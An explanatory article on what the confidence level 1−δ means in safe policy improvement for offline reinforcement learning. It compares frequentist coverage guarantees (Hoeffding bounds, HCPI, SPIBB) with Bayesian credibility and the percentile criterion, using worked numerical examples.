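# What "confidence 1−δ" means in safe policy improvement: frequentist coverage and Bayesian credibility

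## Two probabilities behind one symbol

Safe policy improvement is the problem of using only records of past decisions to compute a new decision policy that is, with a stated confidence, no worse than the one in use. Researchers write this confidence as 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the tolerated probability of failure, often 5%. The problem is part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. It matters most where a bad policy can do harm for a long time before anyone notices. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to show.

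Two families of methods state their guarantees in the same notation. Some use concentration inequalities, theorems that bound how often a sample average strays far from its true mean. In these methods, δ is a failure rate over repeated draws of the dataset in a fixed environment. Others use a posterior, a probability distribution over possible environments after updating on the data by Bayes' rule, and treat δ as a degree of belief about the environment, given the one dataset observed.

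### Policies, returns and environments

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. The environment is whatever responds to those actions. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. Most definitions add a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

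One run of a policy in the environment produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The run's return is its total reward, discounted if the model has a discount. A policy's performance is its expected return in the true environment, which is the average over all possible runs.

The baseline policy is the one in use now, and the new policy must perform at least as well. In many papers, the baseline policy also generated the data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead lets the user choose any performance level as the minimum. The logged dataset contains past transitions or whole runs, and the algorithm cannot collect more.

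Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, put these pieces together in what has become the usual way. They ask for a new policy such that

> Pr( performance of new policy ≥ performance of baseline − ζ ) > 1 − δ

where ζ (zeta) is a tolerated shortfall. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) has nearly the same line, again with a bare P for the probability. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the goal in words, as improvement on the true environment "with high probability". A probability has to range over something that could have come out differently, and a bare P does not identify it. Once someone has computed a policy and the environment is what it is, the new policy either beats the baseline or doesn't.

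### Where chance enters

Safe policy improvement involves three sources of uncertainty: how a single run turns out, which dataset the logging process produces, and which of the possible environments is the true one. The first two are random, but there is only one true environment, and we need not assume it was drawn at random. A probability over environments describes what someone knows about which one is true.

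The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses two thought experiments to separate randomness in the returns from ignorance of the environment. In the first, the same policy runs many times in a single, fully known environment. The returns differ from run to run, and the survey calls this spread internal uncertainty. In the second, the policy runs several times in each of many sampled environments, and the spread among the average returns for each environment is parametric uncertainty. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, using "aleatoric" for uncertainty in the system and "epistemic" for uncertainty about the model.

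In safe policy improvement, δ does not cover the randomness of individual runs, because performance is already an average over runs. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a general objective that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It takes an expectation over runs in a given environment, then applies a risk measure, such as a low percentile, over the uncertain environments only. The paper's smallest example has a start state and an end state. Each step from the start state gives a reward of 1, and the process then stays there with probability X and otherwise ends. With discount factor γ, the performance v satisfies v = 1 + γXv, so v = 1/(1 − γX). For γ = 0.9, v is about 1.8 if X is 0.5 and about 5.3 if X is 0.9. Runs vary in length in both cases, but performance is a single number for any given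 X, so it is uncertain only because X is unknown.

A policy can meet its guarantee and still do badly on a particular occasion. For example, a treatment policy that succeeds nine times in ten fails one patient in ten without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the environment staying the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that their probabilistic guarantees become approximate if the mechanisms behind the data drift, and the same caution applies to a posterior learned from last year's records.

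With the run averaged away, δ can range over datasets or over environments.

### The two guarantees

Let M stand for the environment, D for the dataset, π for the new policy and ρ(π, M) for its performance in M. Let B(D) be a lower bound on that performance, computed from the data. A cautious user adopts π only if B(D) is at least the performance of the baseline. The coverage guarantee is

> P over D [ B(D) ≤ ρ(π, M) | M ] ≥ 1 − δ

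and the credibility guarantee is

> P over M [ B(D) ≤ ρ(π, M) | D ] ≥ 1 − δ

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, state the contrast in a short passage, their Remark 2.1. Under Bayesian assumptions the true transition probabilities are the random variable and the guarantee is conditional on the dataset. In the frequentist approach the dataset is the random variable and the guarantee is conditional on the transition probabilities. (They take the rewards as known, so the transition probabilities are all there is to learn about M.)

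Both lines have the same inequality inside the brackets and the same number on the right. In the second line, the variable after "over" and the variable after the upright bar, which is read as "given", swap places.

In the coverage line, "given M" fixes the environment, and "P over D" refers to the files that would result from repeatedly running the logging process in it. For a policy fixed in advance, ρ(π, M) is a single unknown number, while the bound B(D) varies between files. The probability is the share of files for which the bound is at or below the true performance. This statement needs no prior, but because M is unknown, it is useful only if it holds for every environment the method allows for, including the least favourable.

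In the credibility statement, "given D" means that the dataset is fixed. B(D) is then a known number, while ρ(π, M) varies as M ranges over the posterior. The probability is the total posterior weight of the environments in which the policy performs at least as well as the bound. Calculating it doesn't involve a second dataset, but it does require a prior, because there is no posterior without one.

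*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) writes the policy as F(D) and the bound as G(D) in its frequentist version, both functions of the dataset D. When an algorithm picks the policy from the same dataset, the bound and the return it is meant to bound both depend on the data, so a coverage guarantee has to hold for the whole procedure. The Bayesian version is the percentile criterion, which selects the policy that maximizes the return level exceeded with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This search over policies treats the data as fixed.

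The frequentist and Bayesian proofs can be so similar that the difference is easy to miss. Petrik and Russell build ambiguity sets, which are sets of plausible environments, and use a policy's return in the worst of these environments as a lower bound on its true return. They prove the bound valid once for sets built from Hoeffding's inequality and once for sets built from a posterior. Both proofs require that, for each state-action pair, the probability that the set misses the true transition probabilities is at most δ divided by the number of pairs, so the total probability of failure is at most δ. The proofs differ only in the subscript on P and the symbol after the conditioning bar.

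Even Petrik and Russell use "safe" loosely. They define a safe estimate of return by the credibility formula, which is conditional on the data, but in their theorem for the Hoeffding sets they prove the coverage formula and call the resulting estimate safe as well. Read literally, this step does not follow, because a statement about repeated datasets does not by itself give a posterior probability. Presumably they mean "safe" in whichever sense fits the context, as Remark 2.1 permits.

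Laroche and colleagues are harder to classify. They start from a percentile criterion in which M explicitly comes from the posterior, and they describe their bounds as Bayesian, in contrast to the frequentist bounds of importance sampling, which reweights logged returns to estimate how a different policy would have done. But the form of their main theorem looks like that of a coverage result. They prove improvement in the true environment "with high probability 1 − δ", with an error term that contains the logarithm of a fraction whose numerator has the number of states in an exponent and whose denominator is δ. Petrik and Russell's Hoeffding sets have a term of the same form, and there the probability is over datasets.

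Thomas and colleagues use δ to define safety for both algorithms and policies. An algorithm is safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the floor is at most δ. A policy is safe if one can ensure "with confidence 1 − δ" that it clears the floor, which they describe as "a statement about our belief" given the observed data. The definition for algorithms is a coverage statement, but their explanation of the definition for policies sounds like credibility, even though their method uses no prior.

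### A running example: 20 trials

Both quantities can be calculated exactly in a very small case. Each run either succeeds, for a return of 1, or fails, for a return of 0, so a policy's performance is its probability of success. The baseline has a long record and is known to succeed with probability 0.70. The new policy was fixed in advance and tried 20 times. The only data are the number of successes, and the only unknown is θ (theta), the new policy's true success probability. The tolerated failure probability δ is 5%, with no allowance for shortfall. The new policy should be adopted only if one can certify that it outperforms the baseline with high probability, a decision that *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes as the deployment problem.

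Start with coverage. An exact binomial test approves the new policy when the count reaches a cutoff, and the cutoff must keep the false approval rate within 5%. That rate is the frequency, over repeated sets of 20 trials, with which the rule approves a policy worse than the baseline. A higher θ makes a high count more likely, so the hardest case to guard against is a policy that sits right at 0.70. For θ = 0.70 the chances of the top counts are

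- 18 successes: 190 × 0.7¹⁸ × 0.3² = 2.7846%
- 19 successes: 20 × 0.7¹⁹ × 0.3 = 0.6839%
- 20 successes: 0.7²⁰ = 0.0798%

which sum to 3.5483%. Exactly 17 successes would add another 7.16% and take the total to 10.7%, well over the limit. The cutoff is therefore 18, and the false approval rate is at most 3.5%. For a policy that is clearly worse it is far lower: at θ = 0.60 the chance of 18 or more successes is about 0.4%.

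The Bayesian credibility rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the trials. After s successes in 20 trials, the posterior for θ is the Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 21 − s. The rule approves when the posterior risk, which is the posterior probability that θ lies below 0.70, is less than 5%.

The calculation reduces to another binomial sum because the same Beta distribution describes the (s + 1)-th smallest of 21 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. That number is below 0.70 exactly when at least s + 1 of the 21 are. So the posterior risk after 18 successes equals the chance of 19 or more successes in 21 trials with success probability 0.70, which is 2.15% + 0.50% + 0.06% = 2.71%. As a check, 19 or more successes occur if the first 20 trials contain at least 19, with probability 0.76%, or if they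 contain exactly 18 and the last trial succeeds, with probability 0.7 × 2.78% = 1.95%. These also add up to 2.71%.

| Successes in 20 | Chance of at least this many if θ = 0.70 | Posterior risk, uniform prior | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.8% | 19.8% | reject |
| 17 | 10.7% | 8.6% | reject |
| 18 | 3.5% | 2.7% | approve |
| 19 | 0.76% | 0.56% | approve |
| 20 | 0.08% | 0.06% | approve |

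The lower bound B(D) gives the same results. After 18 successes, the exact 95% lower confidence bound on θ is about 0.717 and the 5% point of the posterior is about 0.729, both above 0.70. After 17 successes, they are about 0.656 and 0.671, both below 0.70. *LiSA* (2026), a method for adapting safety policies over time, uses a Bayesian rule of this kind. It puts a candidate item forward only when the δ-quantile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70 and δ at 5%, this is the Bayesian rule in the table. The accompanying proof shows that, given the counts, the probability that the item's true rate lies below the threshold is at most δ.

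The two rules therefore approve and reject exactly the same datasets, but their δs measure different things. The 3.5% is a property of the cutoff of 18, so it can be calculated before the trials begin and is the same whether the count turns out to be 18 or 20. The 2.7% is the posterior risk after 18 successes, and it falls to 0.06% if all 20 trials succeed. It also depends on the uniform prior, which put a 70% probability on the new policy being worse before any trials. A different prior would change the posterior risk for the same 18 successes but would not affect the 3.5%.

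## The case for coverage: a guarantee about the procedure

The main attraction of coverage is that its guarantee does not depend on anyone's opinion of the new policy, and the 3.5% limit on false approvals in the running example is one such guarantee. A hospital, a regulator and a patient may disagree about how promising a new treatment policy is and share no prior. They can still agree on how often a rule errs in any given environment, because they can calculate or simulate it.

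### Neyman's argument

The idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), which defines probability as a share of a specified set of possible results. A constant, unlike a random variable, has the same value throughout that set, so the probability that it lies between two limits is either 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which. One of Neyman's examples is the thousandth decimal of π, which is unknown to most people but not random. Another is the average income of London's residents in 1935. Neyman saw "no practical meaning" in asking for the probability that it lay between £100 and £300.

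The performance of a policy fixed in advance is a constant of this kind. Neyman's solution was to attach the probability to the limits, which vary from sample to sample. Before seeing the data, the statistician chooses a rule for computing limits that must enclose the constant with the stated probability, whatever its true value. If only a lower limit matters, this requirement is the coverage guarantee for B(D).

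In a footnote, Neyman compares his theory of probability and its rivals to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry. Each is legitimate if its postulates are consistent, and the choice between them in applied work is a matter of taste, guided by convenience and empirical facts. The most relevant fact here is that observed frequencies in a well-arranged random experiment settle close to the calculated probabilities. Anyone can therefore test a coverage claim by picking an environment, generating many datasets and counting the failures. Lehmann (1994), in *Jerzy Neyman*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, writes that Neyman's approach came to dominate theoretical statistics over the following decades.

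An obvious objection is that nobody will ever rerun the logging process. But the repetitions need not involve the same problem. Suppose a company applies valid 95% procedures to 1,000 unrelated problems. The chance of a false approval is at most 5% in each, so the expected number of false approvals is at most 50, whatever the 1,000 environments are like. No one has to assume anything about how those environments are distributed. (The 50 is a limit on the number of bad approvals, which is not the same as the chance that a particular approved policy is bad.)

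### From logged runs to a lower bound

Thomas and colleagues apply this standard to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm takes a set of logged runs, a performance floor and a value of δ, and returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found". The safety guarantee must hold in every environment that fits the Markov model, even if the program observes only part of the state, and however the user sets the algorithm's other parameters.

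The new policy has never run, so importance sampling estimates its performance by weighting the logged runs. At every step, the algorithm divides the probability that the new policy would take the logged action by the probability that the logging policy took it, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose the logging policy chose between treatments A and B with equal probability and the new policy would choose A with probability 0.8. A two-step run then has a weight of 1.6² = 2.56 if both actions were A, 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 if one was A and the other B, and 0.4² = 0.16 if both were B. Multiplying each return by its weight gives a quantity whose average over the logging process is exactly the new policy's performance. If the new policy takes actions that the logging policy never took, the average is too low, which is an error on the safe side.

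The next step is to turn the sample average into a lower bound. The simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, it limits the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the lower bound

> sample average − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the values, and importance weights can have a very wide range. In the example above, a ten-step run consisting only of A has a weight of about 110 and occurs once in 1,024 runs, and a run with five of each action has a weight of 0.11. The margin would be about 110 times as wide as for values between 0 and 1.

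Thomas and colleagues therefore use an inequality that caps each weighted return at a level c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's performance. If V is the sample variance of the capped values, the bound is

> average of capped values − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2 ln(2/δ) V / n )

A low cap discards part of the return, but a high cap makes the middle term larger. The algorithm picks c using a twentieth of the runs and computes the bound from the others, so the cap doesn't depend on the runs used in the bound. The paper also describes versions based on Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which need less data but rely on approximations, so their error rate can exceed δ.

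### Search first, then test once

To choose and test a candidate policy, the algorithm puts a fifth of the runs in a search set and the rest in a test set. It uses only the search set to predict the lower bound that each policy would get on a sample the size of the test set. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches the floor, it selects the one with the highest predicted performance. If there are none, it selects the one with the highest predicted bound. It then computes the actual bound on the test set for only this candidate and returns the policy if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

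The test runs were not used to choose the candidate, so the candidate counts as fixed in advance when it is tested. A candidate below the floor therefore passes with probability at most δ, even if the search was poor, though a poor search may miss better policies. Testing several policies on the same runs would push the error rate above δ.

"No Solution Found" never counts as a failure. An algorithm that always gave this answer would have perfect coverage but be useless, so users also need to know how often an algorithm finds an improvement. One test used Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 50 logged runs, the concentration version never changed the policy. It produced improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 when cross-validation kept the search close to the initial policy.

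### Bounding the environment instead

Another method is to plan against an ambiguity set built around an estimate of the environment. The Hoeffding set of Petrik and Russell contains every next-state distribution within a certain radius of the observed one. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 to 2. With S states, A actions and n observations of a given state-action pair, the radius follows in three steps.

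1. Take any group of states. The observed share of transitions into the group is an average of n yes-or-no outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds the true probability by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2).
2. The distance between the observed and true distributions is twice the largest such excess over all groups. There are 2^S groups. By the union bound, which limits the chance that at least one of several events occurs to the sum of their chances, the distance reaches ε with probability at most 2^S exp(−nε²/2).
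3. The statement has to hold for all S × A pairs together, so the total chance of failure is at most S × A times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives

> ε = √( (2/n) ln( S A 2^S / δ ) )

To value a policy, the planner assumes at every step that the next state follows the least favourable distribution in the set. By Petrik and Russell's Theorem 3.2, for fixed true transition probabilities, at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets give values that are at or below the true ones for every policy at once. The planner can therefore use all of the data to choose the policy with the highest worst-case value, without a separate test set. It also doesn't need to know how the logging policy chose its actions. However, the method requires a finite list of states and treats the rewards as known.

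The sets can be very large. One of Petrik and Russell's illustrations has three states, one action and ten observed transitions, of which 3 lead to the first state, 2 to the second and 5 to the third. At 90% confidence, the formula gives a radius of about 1.05, which allows more than half of the probability to move. The set therefore includes distributions that give the third state zero probability, even though half of the observed transitions led to it.

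### Falling back on the baseline

Logged data are usually scarcest for actions the baseline seldom takes. A guarantee that needs enough data on every state-action pair fails if even one pair is rare. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), a method from Laroche and colleagues, therefore changes the baseline only where data are plentiful.

The user sets a threshold N. For every state-action pair with fewer than N observations, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a state in which the baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Their estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first and last actions have too few observations, so they keep their probabilities of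 0.1 and 0.2, even though the last has the highest estimated value. The third action gets the remaining 0.7.

Their main theorem gives the shortfall ζ that the user has to tolerate at confidence 1 − δ:

> ζ = ( 4 Vmax / (1 − γ) ) × √( (2/N) ln( 2 S A 2^S / δ ) ) − estimated improvement

Here Vmax is the largest possible size of the return, γ is the discount factor, and the estimated improvement is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the model fitted to the data. The proof merges the rare actions into stretches of baseline behaviour, which leaves a smaller decision problem in which every choice has at least N observations. A concentration bound like the one above then limits the error ε in the model of that smaller problem. This error changes the value of any allowed policy by at most 2εVmax/(1 − γ), an amount that enters twice because the comparison involves two policies.

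Since δ enters through the concentration step and the proof uses no prior, the theorem is a coverage result, even though Laroche and colleagues call their bounds Bayesian. Its advantage over importance sampling is in long runs. Laroche and colleagues cite a finding that the data needed for importance sampling grow exponentially with the length of the run, whereas their own tolerance grows only linearly with the planning horizon for a fixed Vmax. But importance sampling needs no model of the environment and works with infinitely many states.

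### What the guarantees assume

These methods use no prior, but they all assume that the environment stays the same between logging and deployment and behaves as the Markov model describes.

They also need accurate logs. Suppose that in the earlier example the records give the probability of treatment A as 0.5 when it was 0.6. Each logged A then has a weight 1.2 times too large, and a run of ten has one about 6.2 times too large. The bound would no longer be valid, and more data would not fix it. SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, and its proof assumes that the baseline generated the data. When Laroche and colleagues logged data with a random policy, SPIBB still beat its competitors but was not completely safe with small datasets and low thresholds. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that no one can write down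 a doctor's policy as a formula. In their tests, SPIBB performed worse when it had to estimate the baseline from the data.

Finally, the returns must be bounded, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to values within known limits. Thomas and colleagues use these limits to rescale every return to between 0 and 1. A rare catastrophe with a return far outside the assumed range would invalidate the bound even if it never appeared in the data.

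### The price

A bound that holds for every distribution must hold for the worst case, so it is loose for most others. In the running example, Hoeffding's margin for 20 trials at δ = 5% is 0.274. The lower bound is 0.726 after 20 successes and 0.676 after 19, so with a baseline of 0.70, the rule approves the policy only if all 20 trials succeed. A policy whose true success rate is exactly 0.70 is approved 0.08% of the time, although the user was willing to accept 5%. The Hoeffding rule also rejects good policies more often than the exact binomial rule does. If the new policy's true success rate is 0.90, the exact binomial rule approves it 68% of the time and the Hoeffding rule only 12%.

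The capped bound is even looser for a sample this small. With 20 runs and the cap at 1, its middle term alone is 0.45, so even 20 successes give a lower bound of only 0.55. Even without a failure, it would take 30 runs for the bound to exceed 0.70.

Thomas and colleagues measured this caution. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, chosen because it has a long upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns, and computed a 95% lower bound on the mean from each sample. A bound that failed 5% of the time would have exceeded the true mean in about 5,000 of 100,000 trials, but the concentration bound never did. In the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) repeated the test with 1,000,000 trials and again found no failures. The formula explains why, since even with the best choice of cap it typically gives a lower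 bound of about 16 from 20 draws, far below the true mean, and about 94 from 2,000 draws, which is close enough to be useful.

Petrik and Russell found the same pattern with ambiguity sets. In a test with a single decision and five possible next states, their Hoeffding sets at 95% confidence produced no violations in 200 simulated datasets of each size, even though they had made the sets smaller by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible.

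For SPIBB, the price shows up as a sample size. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, solve the formula for N, setting the estimated improvement to zero because nobody knows it in advance:

> N = 32 Vmax² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) × ln( 2 S A 2^S / δ )

With 100 states, 4 actions, Vmax = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the fraction is 1,280,000 and the logarithm is 78.3, so the formula requires about 100 million observations for each state-action pair that the new policy is to change. Tightening δ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only 4.6 to the logarithm, or about 6% more data. The requirement is large mainly because of the small tolerance, the long horizon and the 2^S, which contributes 69 of the 78.3.

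Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the last of these by changing the proof while leaving the algorithm unchanged. They replace each transition with many possible outcomes with a chain of two-way questions that ask whether the process moved to state 1, if not, whether it moved to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two outcomes, so 2^S disappears, although the chain adds extra states to the model. For 100 states, the requirement falls to about 21 million, and a variant based on the Beta distribution lowers it somewhat further. They still describe requirements above 10 million as "infeasible in practice".

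Sharma and colleagues get a much smaller figure by changing the algorithm. Their method departs from the baseline only at state-action pairs that have at least N observations and appear to improve on it. Their bound depends on the number of pairs with at least N observations instead of on the size of the environment. The table applies the three formulas to the same settings, and the last column is calculated as if every pair reached the threshold.

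| States | SPIBB | SPIBB with two-way transitions | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 0.28 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 0.33 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 0.42 million |

Most hospitals could not collect even hundreds of thousands of observations per pair. Sharma and colleagues used a threshold of only 50 on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, and their method deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time.

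In practice, researchers treat N as a setting to tune. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 25-state grid with thresholds as low as 5 to 20. For N = 20 and δ = 0.1, their theorem gives a tolerance of about 126 before subtracting the estimated improvement. The baseline's performance is 0.4 and returns cannot be negative, so no policy could fall short of the baseline by more than 0.4. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at these settings. The evidence for safety comes from the experiment. They generated 100,000 datasets and found that, with N = 20, even the average of the worst 1% of runs stayed above the baseline. This is good evidence about this grid, but it does not cover every environment as a proof would.

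They also compared SPIBB with High Confidence Policy Improvement, trying three versions and a range of values for δ. The best results came with δ = 0.9, which nominally allows failure nine times out of ten, yet they described its results as near safe. A user who took that δ literally would have rejected a method that did rather well.

Neyman (1977), in a later defence of frequentist statistics, quotes a critic who made a related complaint about "the impossibility of utilizing all the information". The complaint also applies to these bounds. If a clinic knows from similar treatments that a success rate below 0.5 is very unlikely, it cannot use that knowledge in any of them.

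Abstention can recover some of the lost power without a prior. *Policy Learning with Abstention* deals with one-step decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, and keeps the split between search and test data. On the search data, the algorithm finds a group of near-optimal policies and abstains for patients on whom they disagree. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often it does so. Where the algorithm abstains, the candidate policy uses the baseline's decision, so it differs from current practice only where the evidence is fairly clear. The algorithm tries up to five values of the bonus, tests the resulting candidates one by one at level δ/5, and returns the first whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

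This lower bound uses a normal approximation rather than a concentration inequality, so its coverage is only approximate in finite samples. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline no more often than the intended rate of 0.05. With 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than either version of High Confidence Policy Improvement in the comparison. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than a simpler method that picks the policy with the highest estimated value and puts it through the same test.

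## The case for credibility: a probability given the data observed

A hospital deciding whether to change a treatment policy has one set of records and will treat its patients in one environment. On the Bayesian view, it needs the probability that the new policy is worse given those records, and any records it might have collected but didn't are irrelevant. If Petrik and Russell's safe estimate of return is low, the hospital knows that the new policy may perform poorly. It can then keep the baseline, collect more data or look for a better model.

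Neyman objected that an unknown constant is not random. Bayesians reply that a probability can describe incomplete knowledge of a constant, as when a doctor calls a treatment "probably better".

Credibility also lets the decision maker use prior knowledge. In the running example, 17 successes in 20 trials left a posterior risk of 8.6% under the uniform prior, too high for approval. Suppose the clinic had earlier tried a nearly identical policy, with 16 successes in 20 trials, and considers those trials as informative about the new policy as trials of the new policy itself. Its prior is then Beta(17, 5), which gives a 19.8% probability that the new policy is worse than the baseline, compared with 70% under the uniform prior. After 17 successes in the 20 new trials, the posterior is Beta(34, 8) and the posterior risk is 4.6%, low enough for approval.

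A cutoff of 17 doesn't give 95% coverage, because a policy whose true success rate is just below 0.70 would pass in almost 10.7% of datasets, about twice the 5% limit. A Bayesian accepts this error rate because the earlier trials make such a policy less likely, but someone who doubts that the two policies are alike has no reason to.

### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, turned this view into a rule for choosing policies. They presented the percentile criterion as a compromise between optimism and pessimism about an uncertain environment. It looks for a policy π and a return level y that

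> maximize y, subject to P over M [ ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ] ≥ 1 − δ

For a fixed policy, the best y is the δ-quantile of its performance under the posterior. The criterion selects the policy with the highest such quantile. At δ = 0 it maximizes the worst-case return, and at δ = 0.5 it maximizes the median return. If the baseline's performance is known, the hospital can adopt the chosen policy when y is at least that high. If it is unknown, the hospital needs the posterior for the difference in performance between the two policies in the same environment.

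The criterion does not measure how badly a policy performs in the remaining environments. At δ = 5%, a policy that falls slightly short of y in the worst 5% of environments ranks no higher than one that fails disastrously there.

How hard the criterion is to compute depends on what is uncertain. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found an efficient solution for the case where the transition probabilities are known and the rewards have a normal posterior. Let x be the list of expected discounted visits to each state-action pair under a policy. Performance is then the sum of each reward multiplied by its number of visits, and it also has a normal posterior. If m is the vector of posterior mean rewards and Σ their covariance matrix, the δ-quantile is

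> x·m − z √( xᵀ Σ x )

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. Maximizing this over the visit counts that some policy can produce is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

For example, suppose treatment A has a posterior mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and treatment B has a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 5% quantiles are 0.18 for A and 0.64 for B, so B is the better choice by this measure despite its lower mean. If the two errors are independent, giving A to 8% of patients and B to the rest raises the 5% quantile slightly, to 0.65, because the errors partly cancel.

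### Why the general problem is hard

The problem is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain, or when the rewards can have any posterior. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and one that did would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

The difficulty comes from having to choose which environments to ignore. If 100 equally likely environments approximate the posterior and δ = 5%, a policy may fall short of y in any five of them, which gives the algorithm about 75 million possible choices. With 1,000 environments and 50 to ignore, there are about 10⁸⁵. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem left after each choice is easy. If the transitions are uncertain, that problem can also be NP-hard, because planning against the worst member of a general ambiguity set is NP-hard, as Behzadian and colleagues note.

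A problem with many possible choices can still be easy if there is a shortcut. The usual shortcut for Markov decision processes is dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. It fails here because all the states share one unknown environment, and you can't find a low percentile of a total by adding the low percentiles of its parts.

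Delage and Mannor also proposed an approximation for uncertain transitions. It maximizes the expected return under the posterior, estimated from the posterior's means and covariances. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the result's distance from the optimum of the percentile criterion shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The distance can therefore be largest when data are scarce, which is when the choice between policies is most uncertain.

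Computation is still an obstacle for more recent Bayesian methods. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, say that earlier methods either scale poorly or restrict the posterior too much. They replace the expectation over all environments with a weighted average over a subset of models, and prove a bound on the resulting error in the objective.

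### A worked example with 11 transitions

In a very small problem, applying the percentile criterion only requires computing a posterior and taking a quantile. A poster by Petrik and Russell uses a start state with one action, which leads to one of three states worth 10, 5 and −1. Of the 11 logged transitions, 4 go to the first state, 6 to the second and 1 to the third.

Inserting these frequencies gives (4 × 10 + 6 × 5 − 1)/11 = 6.27, an estimate with no guarantee. The Bayesian calculation starts from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With a uniform prior, the posterior adds one to each count, giving Dirichlet(5, 7, 2). Each draw from it is a possible set of transition probabilities, which determines a return. For example, a draw of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) gives 5.4, and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives 7.4. The 80% bound is the level that 80% of the draws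 exceed.

The poster reports a bound of 5.8 and a true value of 6.3, but both figures appear to be mistakes. The true probabilities it lists are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which give a true value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 5.3. The 20% quantile of the return under Dirichlet(5, 7, 2) is about 5.2, and the posterior probability that the return exceeds 5.8 is only about 57%. The example still works with these corrections, because the bound of 5.2 is just below the true value and the estimate of 6.27 is almost one point too high.

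With a single action there is no policy to choose, but with several states and actions, choosing a policy requires maximizing the quantile over all policies, and the hardness result applies.

### Credible regions as ambiguity sets

A common way to avoid this hardness is to plan against an ambiguity set, as in the Hoeffding method, but to set its size using the posterior. Dynamic programming works again if the least favourable transition probabilities in the set can be chosen separately for each state-action pair. Petrik and Russell construct a credible region for each pair as follows.

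1. Draw many sets of transition probabilities from the posterior. They use 1,000 per pair.
2. Average the draws to find the centre of the region.
3. Measure each draw's distance from the centre in the same way as for the Hoeffding sets.
4. Sort the distances and choose as the radius the smallest one that leaves no more than a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws outside, with S states and A actions.

Their Theorem 3.3 states that, given the dataset, the posterior probability is at least 1 − δ that the worst-case values are at or below the true values for all policies at once. The planner can therefore again choose the policy with the highest worst-case return.

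The theorem assumes that sampling error is negligible, and larger problems need more draws to meet that assumption. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 5%, each region may leave out only one draw in 8,000, so 1,000 draws are too few to locate that quantile.

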